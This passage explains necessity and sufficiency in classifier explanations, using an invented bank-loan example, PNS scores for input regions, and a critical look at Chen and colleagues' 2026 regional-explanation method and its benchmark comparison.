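A more permissive view is that necessity and sufficiency have no single correct measure. They depend on a chosen *context*, which is a distribution over inputs. In a given context, the sufficiency of a factor is the probability of the class given the factor, and its necessity is the probability of the factor given the class. These are QCA's consistency and coverage, except that the user may choose a context other than the observed cases, including one produced by an intervention.

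In the invented records of 100 applicants, ten were unemployed women without property. Suppose half of them save. If the context consists of their forms with only the employment entry changed, a job has a sufficiency of 0 for acceptance. If it consists of the same women after they find jobs, the sufficiency is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but for different questions. Working out the second still requires an experiment or an equation like P = E ∧ S, so choosing a context makes the need for causal knowledge explicit but doesn't remove it.

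### Regional explanations

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, apply similar ideas to neural networks with continuous inputs. They state plainly that they are explaining the trained model and not causal mechanisms in the world. Their method looks for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that the output falls in B when, and only when, the input is in A. It scores a pair of regions by drawing one input from inside A and another from outside:

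PNS(A, B) = P(f(x) ∈ B | x ∈ A) × P(f(x) ∉ B | x ∉ A).

The name stands for the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, which Pearl defined for a single yes-or-no cause. For the bank's 100 applicants, with acceptance as B, the scores are:

| Region A | Accepted inside A | Rejected outside A | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45/60 | 40/40 | 0.75 |
| E ∧ M | 35/35 | 55/65 | 0.85 |
| E ∧ P | 30/30 | 55/70 | 0.79 |
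| E ∧ (M ∨ P) | 45/45 | 55/55 | 1 |

A single AXp always scores 1 for sufficiency, but it loses points if applicants can qualify in another way. The best region is the whole rule, so a regional explanation is closer to a summary of the classifier than to a reason for one decision.

The definition has a weakness when features are correlated. A region defined by the broker's tick alone would score a perfect 1, even though the bank's program never reads the tick. The training procedure partly protects against this because it learns which features to use for A and fills in the others from different instances. If it used only the tick, it would combine one applicant's tick with another's job and property, and the score would fall to zero.

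Chen and colleagues describe A by a quadratic boundary, such as an ellipse, which can follow the data more closely than a box but still has a readable formula. They compared the method with 17 others on four datasets, using test data that the explanations had not been fitted to:

| Dataset | PNS, Chen and colleagues | PNS, best of the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 |
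| Serious loan delinquency | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German credit risk | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The comparison favours Chen and colleagues' method, which trains on a version of the score used in the comparison. Six of the rival methods normally return features instead of regions, so Chen and colleagues had to convert those methods' results into boxes. On the German credit data, their method's lead is also small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.020 for their method and 0.034 for the runner-up.

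They also used the regions to choose more German credit applicants to label for training. They picked people whom the model confidently placed in the target class but who lay just outside A. Retraining on these people produced a more accurate model than retraining on randomly chosen applicants or on those about whom the model was least certain. The people chosen tended to be older, to have longer loans and to be single men, so the regions revealed a group the explanation did not yet cover.
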